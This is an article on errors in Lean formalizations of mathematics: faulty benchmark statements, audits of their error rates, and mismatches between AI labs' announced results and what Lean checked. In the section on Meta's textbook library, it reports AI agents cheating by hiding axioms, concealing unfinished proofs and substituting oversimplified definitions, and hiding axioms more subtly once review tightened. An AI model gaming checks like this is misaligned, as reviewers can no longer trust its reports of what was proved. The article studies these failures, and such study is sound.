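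The Lean version of another ProofNet exercise omits a condition from the conclusion. The exercise is to prove that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p that divides the size of the group. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312. Taking p = 1 gives the subgroup with one element, which is always normal, and this is enough to prove the Lean statement.

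Restricting a theorem to a special case also weakens it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives an example from ProofNet about inner product spaces, which are vector spaces with lengths and angles. The exercise covers spaces over the real or complex numbers, but the Lean version covers only the complex ones.

Sometimes a formal statement omits part of the problem. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0 when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, and to determine when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. A later version by the company Harmonic adds that equality holds exactly when a = b = c.

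Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof are awkward to formalize for a related reason. If the Lean statement already contains the answer, the prover doesn't have to find it, which may have been the hard part. *Formal Conjectures* leaves a separate blank for the answer, but a solver may fill it with something useless. If the problem asks which numbers have a certain property, a solver could answer "the set of numbers with that property", and the proof would be immediate. A person therefore still has to decide whether an answer that Lean has verified as correct actually answers the question.

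### Hypotheses that cannot all be true

A contradiction implies everything, so a theorem with contradictory hypotheses is true whatever its conclusion. CombiBench contained an example based on a problem about an infinite word made of the letters a and b. The word has minimal period N, meaning that it repeats with period N and no shorter period. The Lean version defined minimality as the condition that no natural number smaller than N is a period.

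The natural numbers include 0, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. So 0 counts as a period of every word, which contradicts the hypothesis. N is at least 3 in this problem, so this contradiction always arises. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show an AI model's proof that derives `False` from the hypotheses in a few lines and then concludes that the theorem holds, without using any of the combinatorics. CombiBench has since corrected the statement. Requiring the smaller period to be greater than 0 is enough to remove the contradiction.

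Zero causes another contradiction in FormalMATH. The problem is to prove that n divides a_n for a sequence in which, for every positive n, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The Lean version omits "positive". Mathlib gives 0 an empty list of divisors, so for n = 0 the hypothesis requires an empty sum, which is 0, to equal 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence satisfies this, so the statement is vacuous. It looks like an ordinary number theory problem, and most readers would probably take a while to notice the error.

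Reading the proof is a good way to find such errors, especially when it is suspiciously short. *Ground False* and other audits of ProofNet combine provers with human review. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes running a prover on the benchmark and then checking by hand whether the resulting proofs relied on a flaw.

### Definitions, word order and stray variables

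A statement can have all the right conditions and still use the wrong definition. Erdős problem 274 is roughly the question of whether one can split a group into pieces of different sizes, each a shifted copy of a subgroup, so that every element is in exactly one piece. An early version in *Formal Conjectures* used mathlib's `Partition` for subgroups, which requires the subgroups to generate the whole group rather than cover it. In the integers, for example, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together generate every integer, because 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1.

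A formal statement can also use the wrong distance, which *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025) lists among common Lean mistakes. The obvious way to write a point in the plane is as a list of two real numbers, with the type `Fin 2 → ℝ`. Mathlib defines distance on this type as the largest difference in any coordinate, so the distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is 4, not 5. Ordinary Euclidean space has a separate type.

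Authors also write faulty definitions of their own. One in *Formal Conjectures* was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. Coefficients above a polynomial's degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Any theorem about such polynomials would have been vacuous, and reading the theorem alone would not have revealed this.

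The order of "for every" and "there is" also matters. "For every number there is a larger one" is true, but swapping the order gives "there is a number larger than every number", which is false. Erdős problem 944 asks whether a certain kind of graph exists for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1. The first Lean version fixed the set of vertices before introducing k and r, so the graphs for all k and r had to use whatever vertices were given. The corrected version lets the solver choose the vertices along with the graph.

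A misplaced bracket changed the meaning of another Erdős problem, which is to determine whether the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite for a certain function f. The formal version took the upper limit of the statement "f(n)/n is infinite", which is false for every n because f(n) is a whole number. Lean accepted the expression because mathlib also defines upper limits for truth values.

Finally, Lean's auto-implicit feature automatically declares variables that the author forgot to declare. If someone wants to state that n² > 0 whenever n ≠ 0, but types m ≠ 0 by mistake, Lean can treat m as a new number unrelated to n. The statement then means that n² > 0 for every n, provided that some other number isn't zero, which is false for n = 0. With the feature off, Lean reports an unknown variable, which exposes the typo. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning it off for benchmarks, because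 language models make this kind of mistake and the resulting file still compiles.

### Errors in the source

If a problem's text is false, a faithful formal translation of it is false too. ProverBench, a set of 325 problems released by the AI company DeepSeek, includes the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The problem text wrongly gives the integer solutions as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x.

One can check this by substituting y = u + 2x, which gives x² + u² + 4ux + 4x² − 1 = 4ux + 8x² and simplifies to u² − 3x² = 1. This is a Pell equation, and its solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The problem text swaps x and u. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 solve the original equation, since 1 + 16 − 1 = 16, and they give u = 2. The correct formula then gives 2 + √3, which is the case n = 1, but the printed formula gives 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

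The Lean version introduces another error by omitting the condition that u equals y − 2x. Adding it would bring the translation closer to the text, but the theorem would still be false. Someone has to check the mathematics and correct the source first.

More often, the source leaves out something that human readers can fill in. One of Ben Green's open problems is whether, given two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, there must be a composite number that is the sum of one element from each set. Green means this for large N, but read literally, the claim also covers N = 1, where it fails because both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

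Statements also change as people repeat them. In a 1968 paper, Erdős and Hajnal asked about a very large infinite graph whose smaller parts have chromatic number at most ℵ₀, meaning countably many colours are enough for each part. In a 1969 paper, Erdős left out "at most". *Formal Conjectures* reports that the ambiguity became apparent only after people had drafted a Lean version, when commenters on a website and Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found trivial solutions to different readings of the problem.

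Even leading journals print theorems that are false if read literally. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main results of 50 papers into Lean by hand. Manjul Bhargava's theorem about random polynomials of degree n is false for n = 2, but the printed statement omits the condition that n must be at least 3. A paper by Alexander Smith defines a constant as the "least" real number with a certain property when it should be the "greatest".

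Browning and colleagues consider nearly all of these slips trivial, and specialists would probably correct them without noticing. But someone formalizing the theorem has to choose between what the paper says and what its author meant. Browning and colleagues chose the author's presumed meaning, and wrote to the author when they couldn't tell what it was.

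## How many benchmark statements are wrong

Most of the faulty statements in the previous section came from benchmarks. Researchers have audited several benchmarks in full, so benchmarks are the best source on how common misformalizations are. An entry normally pairs a problem in ordinary language with a Lean statement that has `sorry` in place of the proof. A prover has to supply the proof, and its score is the percentage of entries for which Lean accepts one.

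The audits concentrate on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Entries | Problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| miniF2F | 488 | School competitions and olympiads, half for validation and half for testing |
| ProofNet | 371 | Exercises from undergraduate textbooks |
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | Olympiad to undergraduate level, in many fields |
| CombiBench | 100 | Combinatorics |
| ProverBench | 325 | 15 from the American AIME competition, 310 from textbooks and tutorials |

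Creators usually release benchmarks without proofs of the statements. A position paper, *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025), argues that creators should verify everything before release. It estimates that someone who knows Lean could prove a whole dataset within several months, but adds that the field undervalues this work. PutnamBench, a set of problems from a North American university competition, asks users not to publish proofs, so that models can't train on them. Without a proof, a false statement can stay in a benchmark for a long time, because a prover's failure on it looks the same as a failure on a hard problem.

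### Counting faults with a program

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for faults with static checkers, programs that examine a Lean statement without reading the original text. The division checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that each denominator is not zero, and reports a finding if it can't. Other checkers look for subtractions that might go below zero in the natural numbers, or for variables that a statement introduces and never uses. The strictest ones try small values to find a counterexample, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

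The team ran these checkers on 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, which contain 10,318 statements in total, and got 4,833 findings. They count 398 of these findings as certified, meaning that a machine can confirm the fault (one sentence of the paper has 399).

Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading the counts as error rates, and 4,833 findings across 10,318 statements do not show that 47% of the statements are wrong. Many findings are harmless. For example, the division checker would flag the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, although in Lean it holds for every c. The team labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 of them to be real problems. One statement can also produce several findings.

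The 13 versions also overlap heavily. Seven are versions of miniF2F. Two of those seven contain the same formal statements, divided differently into training and test problems, so each has 74 findings. The five benchmarks together have only 6,844 entries.

Half of the certified faults (199 of 398) are axioms in ProverBench files. These axioms invalidate a test, but the theorem statements may still be faithful.

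Static checkers miss faults that show up only when someone compares the Lean code with the text. A reader's comment in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of the Lean community's online discussions, gives an example from ProverBench. The problem says that for any real number α, infinitely many pairs of positive integers p and q satisfy |α − p/q| < 1/q². The Lean version requires a pair for each positive n, but the pair can be the same each time, so one pair is enough. The text is also wrong, because if α is −2, every positive fraction is more than 2 away from it, while 1/q² is at most 1.

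The checkers certified only five faults in the original version of ProofNet, about one for every 74 entries. People who read the same benchmark found far more faults.

### Why the error rate for ProofNet ranges from 32% to 56%

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* reports errors in 118 of ProofNet's 371 Lean 4 entries. The corrected version is called ProofNet#.

In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts judge whether each Lean statement preserved the meaning of the natural-language statement it formalizes. The experts checked 859 pairs, the combined size of miniF2F and ProofNet, and found errors in 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet statements. The paper released the labels as a test set called ConsistencyCheck.

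*Ground False* gives the highest figure. It classifies 104 of 367 ProofNet statements as mathematically false and another 100 as unfaithful but not false. Its corrected benchmark is called ProofNet-Verified.

| Audit of ProofNet | Entries | Share with a fault | How the audit found faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* | 371 | 31.8% | Reading by hand, a prover, a search for counterexamples |
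| Chen and colleagues | 371 | 38.5% | Expert annotators |
| *Ground False* | 367 | 56% | Provability checks, an AI judge, human review |

The criterion probably explains much of the gap. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*, took 300 pairs from ConsistencyCheck, half of which the experts had accepted, and applied a stricter rule. The Lean statement had to restate the text, apart from conversions that a reader sees at a glance. Of the 150 accepted pairs, 56 failed:

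- 36 were equivalent to the text, but seeing this took an argument.
- 12 relied on a reading or an assumption that the text doesn't state.
- 8 were not equivalent to the text.

None of the 150 pairs that the experts had rejected passed.

The sample mixes miniF2F with ProofNet, so it supports only a rough estimate for ProofNet alone. If the same proportions held for ProofNet, adding the 8 clear errors would raise the experts' 38.5% to about 42%, and adding all 56 would raise it to about 61%. The 56% in *Ground False* falls within that range, so two careful teams could report figures almost 20 points apart for the same statements.

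Which criterion is better depends on what it is used for. One ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that every normal operator on a complex inner product space has a square root. The Lean version adds the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The experts accepted the statement because the textbook makes this assumption throughout, but Zhao and colleagues rejected it because the exercise doesn't state the assumption. The experts were right if the goal is to check whether a proof supports what the textbook's author meant. The 36 statements that are equivalent by an argument hardly count as wrong for this purpose either. The stricter rule makes more sense for an automatic pipeline that has to accept or reject thousands of statements, where nobody will supply the missing argument.

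Experts also make plain mistakes. They labelled the Lean version of another exercise consistent, although the theorem is vacuous. The exercise is to show that if two permutations σ and τ move no element in common and their composition is the identity, then neither moves anything. The Lean version instead assumes that, for each element, exactly one of the two moves it. But if only one of them moves an element, their composition can't be the identity, so the hypotheses contradict each other.

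Differences between versions may explain some of the remaining gap. ProofNet first appeared in Lean 3, and several Lean 4 ports exist. *Ground False* covers 367 entries and the other audits cover 371, so the collections can't be identical. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Jason Rute asked whether ProofNet was an automatic translation by design, which would make such errors inevitable and "sort of part of the benchmark". Rute thought the task should probably have been to prove or disprove each statement. Auguste Poiroux answered that ProofNet is also used to grade autoformalizers, by comparing their output with its statements. That use requires the statements to be right. Chen and colleagues describe the statements as human-written and take the 38.5% as a sign of how hard they are for experts to write. Both descriptions could be partly true, since people may have written the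 Lean 3 originals and programs may have ported them.

The count of 104 false statements is the most reliable number here, because whether a Lean statement is false doesn't depend on how strictly someone reads the English. ProofNet may be worse than most benchmarks. *Ground False* applied the same process to six others and found that the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%, so no single error rate describes formal benchmarks in general. The paper attributes the differences in quality mainly to how the benchmarks' creators curated them.

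### miniF2F

The disagreement over miniF2F is even wider. Ospanov and colleagues report discrepancies between the text and the Lean statement in more than half of its problems, compared with Chen and colleagues' 16.4%. Ospanov's group corrected over 300 Lean statements, of which only 16 had been impossible to prove. One of the 16 involved a cube root of a negative number, where mathlib's power function gives (−8)^(1/3) = 1 and school mathematics gives −2.

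Most of the other discrepancies made problems easier. The team labeled 88 problems "simplified", for example because the Lean version had an extra helpful assumption, and 81 "excessively simplified", because the goal had changed a great deal. The 81 excessively simplified problems and the 16 unprovable ones come to 97, or 20% of the benchmark. This is much closer to the experts' 16.4%, which suggests that the two teams disagree mostly about whether small simplifications count as errors.

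An automatic check gives a similar figure. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, used an alignment score to compare the texts with the Lean statements, and flagged 15.2% of the miniF2F test items behind DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published results. These may not be the same statements that the experts flagged. All 438 of the prover's released miniF2F proofs passed the kernel-level audit, so any problem lay in the statements rather than the proofs.

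Ospanov and colleagues released two repaired versions. In miniF2F-v2s (simplified), the text matches the Lean statement and now gives the answer wherever the Lean statement does. miniF2F-v2c (competition) restores the original wording of the olympiad and American competition problems, so a solver has to find the answer as well as prove it.

### The full pipeline, and an abstract that doesn't add up

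The same team tested AI systems starting from the English text, as a human contestant would. An autoformalizer translates each problem, and a prover tries to prove the translation. The researchers then compare the resulting theorem with the original problem and give no credit for proving an excessively simplified version.

The abstract gives the best accuracy of such a pipeline as about 36%. Earlier papers had reported 97% for translation and 69% for proving, which would give about 67% if the two steps succeeded independently. Part of the shortfall arises because the 97% came from an AI judge's assessment of a translator called Herald, and human experts accepted only about 66% of its translations.

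A few sentences later, the abstract says that repairing the benchmark raised the best accuracy to 70% from 40%, although it has just given 36% as the best. The paper's own results explain the confusion. These are the scores on the test problems, in percent:

| Translator and prover | Original miniF2F | miniF2F-v2s | miniF2F-v2c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herald, Goedel-V2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 44.7 |
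| Kimina, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 40.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| Kimina, Goedel-V2 | 49.2 | 69.7 | 61.5 |

The 36%, 40% and 70% match three different pairs of systems. The pair that scored 70% on the repaired benchmark had scored 49% on the original, the best score there, so the repair raised its score by about 20 points, not 30. The introduction gives another figure, 34.8%, for Herald combined with Kimina's prover. Ospanov and colleagues kept the 36% and the 40% in the abstract on the NeurIPS conference site. They may have added stronger provers late and not updated every number.

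Some of the 20-point gain also comes from easier questions, because v2s adds the answers to the English text. On v2c, which hides the answers, the same pair gained about 12 points.

The team also computed scores that gave full credit for excessively simplified proofs. These scores show how the original benchmark misled people. With full credit, the best pair scored 77.5% on the original and 74.2% on v2s. So 28% of the test problems on the original ended in a proof of a much easier theorem, compared with fewer than 5% on v2s. Lean accepted all of these proofs, so an evaluation that counted only accepted proofs would have recorded them all as successes.

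### How faults change a prover's score

Provers normally start from the benchmark's own Lean statement, without a translation step. Here faults push scores in both directions. A false statement lowers the score because nobody can prove it, and a weakened statement raises the score because it is easier than the real problem. Ospanov and colleagues measured both effects by running the same provers before and after the repair. The results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the test problems are typical:

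| Test problems | Number | Solved in the original | Solved in v2s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unprovable in the original | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified in the original | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified in the original | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| All test problems | 244 | 179 | 166 |

On the repaired test set, the prover solved 5 problems that had been impossible and no longer solved 17 that had been too easy. Its score fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. The other four provers also did worse, by 6 to 10 points. Some of the largest losses were on oversimplified validation problems, where an older DeepSeek prover went from solving 26 of 36 to solving 7.

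To isolate the effect of false statements, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified faults from four datasets and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Both models are small by current standards, and a stronger one would presumably solve more of the corrected problems, but no prover could have solved the originals. If the count in *Ground False* is right, no prover could solve more than 263 of the 367 ProofNet statements, or 72%.

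The same team saw the opposite effect when they compared ProofNet with ProofNet#, where repairing the weakened statements lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a believable overall score is no evidence that a benchmark is sound. The mix of faults can also distort comparisons between provers, because one that is good at exploiting easy statements can look stronger than one that is better at the real problems.

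Faulty statements also distort the grading of autoformalizers, because many tests compare an AI translation with the benchmark's own statement. If the benchmark's statement is wrong, a faithful translation fails. A bad translation can also pass by coincidence, for instance when both statements are false, since any two false statements are logically equivalent. According to *Ground False*, these effects make the differences between models look smaller than they are.

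### The corrected versions

Cleaner benchmarks are now available in ProofNet#, ProofNet-Verified and the two versions of miniF2F-v2. ProofNet# keeps all 371 entries, 185 for validation and 186 for testing. It is based on the audit that found the lowest error rate of the three, so if the true rate is closer to 56%, it may still contain dozens of unfaithful statements.

Static checkers still find faults in the corrected sets. Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified one fault in ProofNet#, which is a counterexample, and eight in each version of miniF2F-v2, three of which are counterexamples. Those three seem to contradict Ospanov and colleagues, who say they provide a Lean proof of every statement in miniF2F-v2, because a statement with a valid proof can't have a counterexample. Either the two teams examined different releases or one of them made a mistake. Even a proof of every statement would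 not rule out vacuous or weakened ones.

Corrections can also change a problem's difficulty for reasons unrelated to faults. One ProofNet exercise is about perfect sets, which are closed sets with no isolated points. The original version spells out a definition because mathlib had none at the time. ProofNet# uses mathlib's newer definition, `Perfect`, which comes with many lemmas. The two versions are mathematically interchangeable, but in Lean a prover must show that the definitions agree before it can use those lemmas on the older version.

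A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the exact version of the benchmark it used. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that papers often don't, even for miniF2F, which has at least five widely used variants. They recommend that benchmark creators state which versions of Lean and mathlib they target, so that later users can tell whether a change in score comes from a better prover or from different statements.

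## Research results where the checked theorem was not the announced one

Most benchmark problems have known solutions, so people can notice when a prover's proof is far too easy. An open problem has no known solution to compare with, and very few people may have read its Lean statement before an AI system proves it. Since late 2025, people have found several mismatches between what a company or paper announced and what Lean checked, and some of them involve no translation error.

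### Erdős problem 124 and the easier question

Paul Erdős left a great many unsolved problems scattered through his papers. In about May 2023, Thomas Bloom set up a website to collect them, according to Alexeev's guest post on the Xena blog, *Formalization of Erdős problems*. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, which began in May 2025, includes Lean statements of many of them. Anyone with a prover can therefore start from one of these statements without reading what Erdős wrote.

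In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, on problem 124. Within hours Aristotle found a proof and wrote it in Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic co-founder Vlad Tenev's reaction: "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute."

In the Lean community chat thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. Buzzard replied within an hour that somebody who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm that the statement was right and that nobody had already solved the problem. Buzzard added that the proof was very short, which would be unusual for an interesting open problem.

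Bloom answered later that morning. The proof was correct, and the Lean statement matched a problem that Erdős had posed. But Erdős had posed two versions of it, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

Both versions are about sums of distinct powers of a few fixed bases. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers listed together in increasing order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on, with a separate 1 for each base. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of terms from this list, using each term at most once. Erdős required the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, to add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, these fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

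Brown's criterion, a known result, settles this version. If a list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms. For each base d, the powers of d that come before a term x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By Erdős's condition on the fractions, these sums total at least x − 1 across all the bases, so the criterion applies.

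The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, excludes the 1s and requires the bases to have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7, the list then starts with 3, so Brown's criterion fails at the first step. Bloom wrote that Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on this version.

The easier version appeared on its own in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder one and miswrote it, but added that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may instead have overlooked it. In Terence Tao's account, which Mindplex also quotes, Erdős omitted a key hypothesis, and nobody noticed until Alexeev tried Aristotle on the problem.

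The Lean translation was accurate in this case. Alexeev had called it a faithful formalization of a strengthened form of the problem on the website, and Bloom agreed that it was correct. A reader would find the difference only by comparing the Lean code with the 1996 paper, not with the website.

Baez, a mathematician who writes about the subject online, reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof of Erdős Problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal statement. At the time, Harmonic was crediting Aristotle on its news page with solving multiple Erdős problems that had been open for decades, and Baez lists 480 as the third of them.

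Errors like this are hard to avoid in a collection of open problems. When people formalize a theorem together with its proof, they usually discover a missing hypothesis when they get stuck on the proof. An open conjecture has no proof to reveal such a mistake, and the notes to *Formal Conjectures* acknowledge that stating mathematics without proofs is inherently difficult. By 2026 the collection had 2,615 statements, 1,029 of them open conjectures.

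### OpenAI's October manuscripts

It took three hours of discussion on a chat server to sort out problem 124. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, counted 377 claimed proofs among them and reported three days later that 42% of the manuscripts had Lean code.

Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told the magazine that some of the formalizations appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers claimed, or only parts of them. Commelin had not confirmed this personally. In the November Xena post, Buzzard wrote that of about 290 results with Lean code, around 38 (roughly one in eight) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

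Buzzard's example is Paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture with no restriction on dimension or characteristic. The conjecture, which dates from 1960, says that the multiplicity of a local ring can't go down when one passes to a larger ring in a certain well-behaved way (a "flat" extension). Multiplicity is a number that measures how badly behaved a geometric object is near a point. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not Lech's conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement already.

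OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code for paper 194 proved the paper's main theorem. It published some Lean code alongside each of these papers, and Buzzard has the impression that it did so before some of the formalizations were complete. A reader who sees a paper and a Lean file side by side may wrongly assume that the file verifies the paper. Comparator can't catch this mistake. OpenAI keeps the statement for paper 194 in a folder of comparator challenges, so comparator can confirm that the solution proves Corollary 5.4, but it has no record of the paper's intended main theorem.

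Quanta Magazine reports that a handful of the Lean statements had technical faults, which people could easily fix. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a misplaced minus sign, and none of the three had Lean code. Three papers are too few to prove much, but Lean's kernel would have caught a sign error.

For the remaining 250 or so results, the Lean code at least states something that looks like the main theorem. Nobody had yet tested these results systematically, but Buzzard has no reason to think they would fail. One algebraic topologist complained to Quanta that mathematicians now had to either check everything or concede that all these conjectures were proved, and that they lacked the resources to correct the record. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like raw data for now.

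Comparing a paper's main theorem with a Lean statement can take an expert a few minutes, as it would for problem 124, or far longer. For the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depends on thousands of lines of definitions.

### One exotic sphere or infinitely many

In December OpenAI announced a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces are homeomorphic if their points can be matched one to one, continuously in both directions, and diffeomorphic if the matching can also be smooth in both directions, without corners or creases. The conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional space homeomorphic to the four-dimensional sphere is also diffeomorphic to it. A counterexample is called an exotic four-sphere.

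OpenAI posted six papers, dated 4 December and totalling about 465 pages, together with a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's notes, as summarized in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), the Lean proof covers only the existence of a counterexample and takes a different route from the paper it accompanies. The lead paper uses Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof counts "nonabelian monopoles", which are solutions to certain equations from gauge theory. *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (新智元, 2026) reports further results that the Lean code leaves out.

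| Claim in the papers | Does the Lean proof cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| An exotic four-sphere exists | Yes, by the monopole route |
| Khovanov homology can detect exotic four-spheres | No |
| There are infinitely many different exotic four-spheres | No |
| The exact values of the Yamabe invariant, a number derived from curvature | No |
| Results on how one can assemble these spheres from simpler pieces | No |

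The Lean theorem matches the main announcement, because one counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture. The claims in the other rows still depend on the papers, since the existence of one exotic sphere doesn't imply that there are infinitely many.

Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted by the lead paper, which uses "lasagna modules" that Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. But that route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", Morrison wrote, half joking, and invited readers to use their own AI systems on a new project to formalize it. This is a striking change in mathematicians' expectations, since a few years ago almost no research paper came with a formal proof and nobody held that against it.

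OpenAI also disclosed in its notes that nobody had run Lean or comparator when the files went into the public repository. By the next day, a third party had compiled the proof and checked which axioms it depended on, according to 新智元. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) begins instead by asking whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden extra assumptions. It records that OpenAI's file still listed the formalization's review status as "unchecked".

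Bastounis and colleagues object to a different kind of gap in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which the Lean theorem is right but the written proof is not the proof checked in Lean.

### Meta's 26 textbooks

With a single conjecture, specialists know what the theorem should say and have a reason to check that it does. In May 2026 researchers at Meta released a library too large for anyone to check this way. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how thousands of AI agents built it by translating 26 open-access textbooks into Lean. The abstract calls the result a "verified library" of over 45,000 Lean declarations, in 500,000 lines of code.

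The books contain 4,007 definitions, theorems and other statements that the team wanted to formalize. The team counts 2,855 of them, or 71.3%, as successes. The success rate ranges from 98.9% for a course on real analysis, which mathlib already covers well, to 40.0% for one on Lie groups.

For each statement, an AI agent first found the matching Lean declaration. Three AI judges then scored its faithfulness, proof integrity, and code quality. The judges could consult a dependency graph of the declarations, and a program flagged suspicious patterns such as empty definitions. Human experts inspected the formalization of one of the 26 books and broadly agreed with the judges. For the other 25, the evidence that the Lean statements mean what the textbooks mean comes mainly from language models.

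A theorem counts as a success if its own proof is complete, even if it relies on a lemma from the same book that contains a `sorry`. Only the lemma counts as a failure. The share of statements that Lean has proved all the way down to the axioms is therefore at most 71.3% and may well be lower.

Rammal and colleagues report that some agents cheated by hiding axioms deep in the code or putting a `sorry` behind a helper lemma. The most disruptive agents replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified definition. Every later theorem about manifolds then compiled under its familiar name but was about something else. When the team made its reviews stricter, the agents hid their axioms in subtler ways. The team concedes that the code's overall quality is still below that of Lean code written by experts.

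Several people who built Lean's mathematical library object to this style of work in general. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but alarmed by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They think a careless effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. Alonso (2026), reviewing the post in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, takes their position to be that a poor formalization of known results is worse than none. They would rather discard deficient AI code and redo it, with plenty of help from AI, than clean it up.

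The manifold example supports the claim that a wrong definition is "worse than none". People know when a definition is missing because they can't state theorems that need it, but they can carry on with a wrong one, and someone who fixes it later has to repair everything built on it. The case is weaker if people treat such a library as a rough draft. Rammal and colleagues come close to doing so when they write that humans will probably play a key role in turning it into a proper extension of mathlib.

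Meta's later work has moved closer to the critics' position. In slides from June, Meta (2026) listed working with Lean experts on faithfulness checking and "anti-cheating" among its next steps. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) then presented 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited every target statement, and the AI agents supply only what lies between the library and that statement. As in Anthropic's Fermat project, errors in the agents' work can't change what the final theorem states.

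### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

OpenAI's disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture has held up, although a paper claimed within a day to have refuted it. The conjecture is about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Any group can be used to build a much larger object called its von Neumann algebra, and different groups often produce the same algebra. In about 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this can't happen for groups that are ICC, meaning that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, and that also have Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity.

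On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to the conjecture, with 37,000 lines of Lean. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026), a specialist paper from the same month, accepts it. According to the paper, OpenAI's construction gives an infinite family of different groups that have both properties and share the same von Neumann algebra. The paper also gives its own counterexample, so the conjecture's failure doesn't depend on OpenAI's code. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, records the conjecture as disproved and notes that the infinite family also answers a weaker question, whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra.

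J. L. Nielsen argued the opposite on 2 August. The fullest account is by 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*. Nielsen claimed that one of OpenAI's groups has neither of the two properties, and proposed three possible explanations for why Lean had accepted the proof anyway:

- The code's definition of property (T) doesn't match Kazhdan's.
- The proof covers only part of the group, and the code credits it to the whole.
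- The group in the code isn't the one in OpenAI's written description.

Each of these would be a serious misformalization, and the argument had some substance. A central element commutes with everything, so its only conjugate is itself. A group with a central element other than the identity therefore can't be ICC. Nielsen traced the lemmas that establish ICC in the code and concluded that they deal with a transformed version of the group and never directly cover the central elements. Whether the lemmas apply to the final group depends on how two parts of the construction fit together.

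Nielsen did not settle whether the other group in the pair is ICC, but admitted that the lemmas might well prove that it is. The abstract of Nielsen's paper, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, nevertheless ends with the words "The conjecture remains open."

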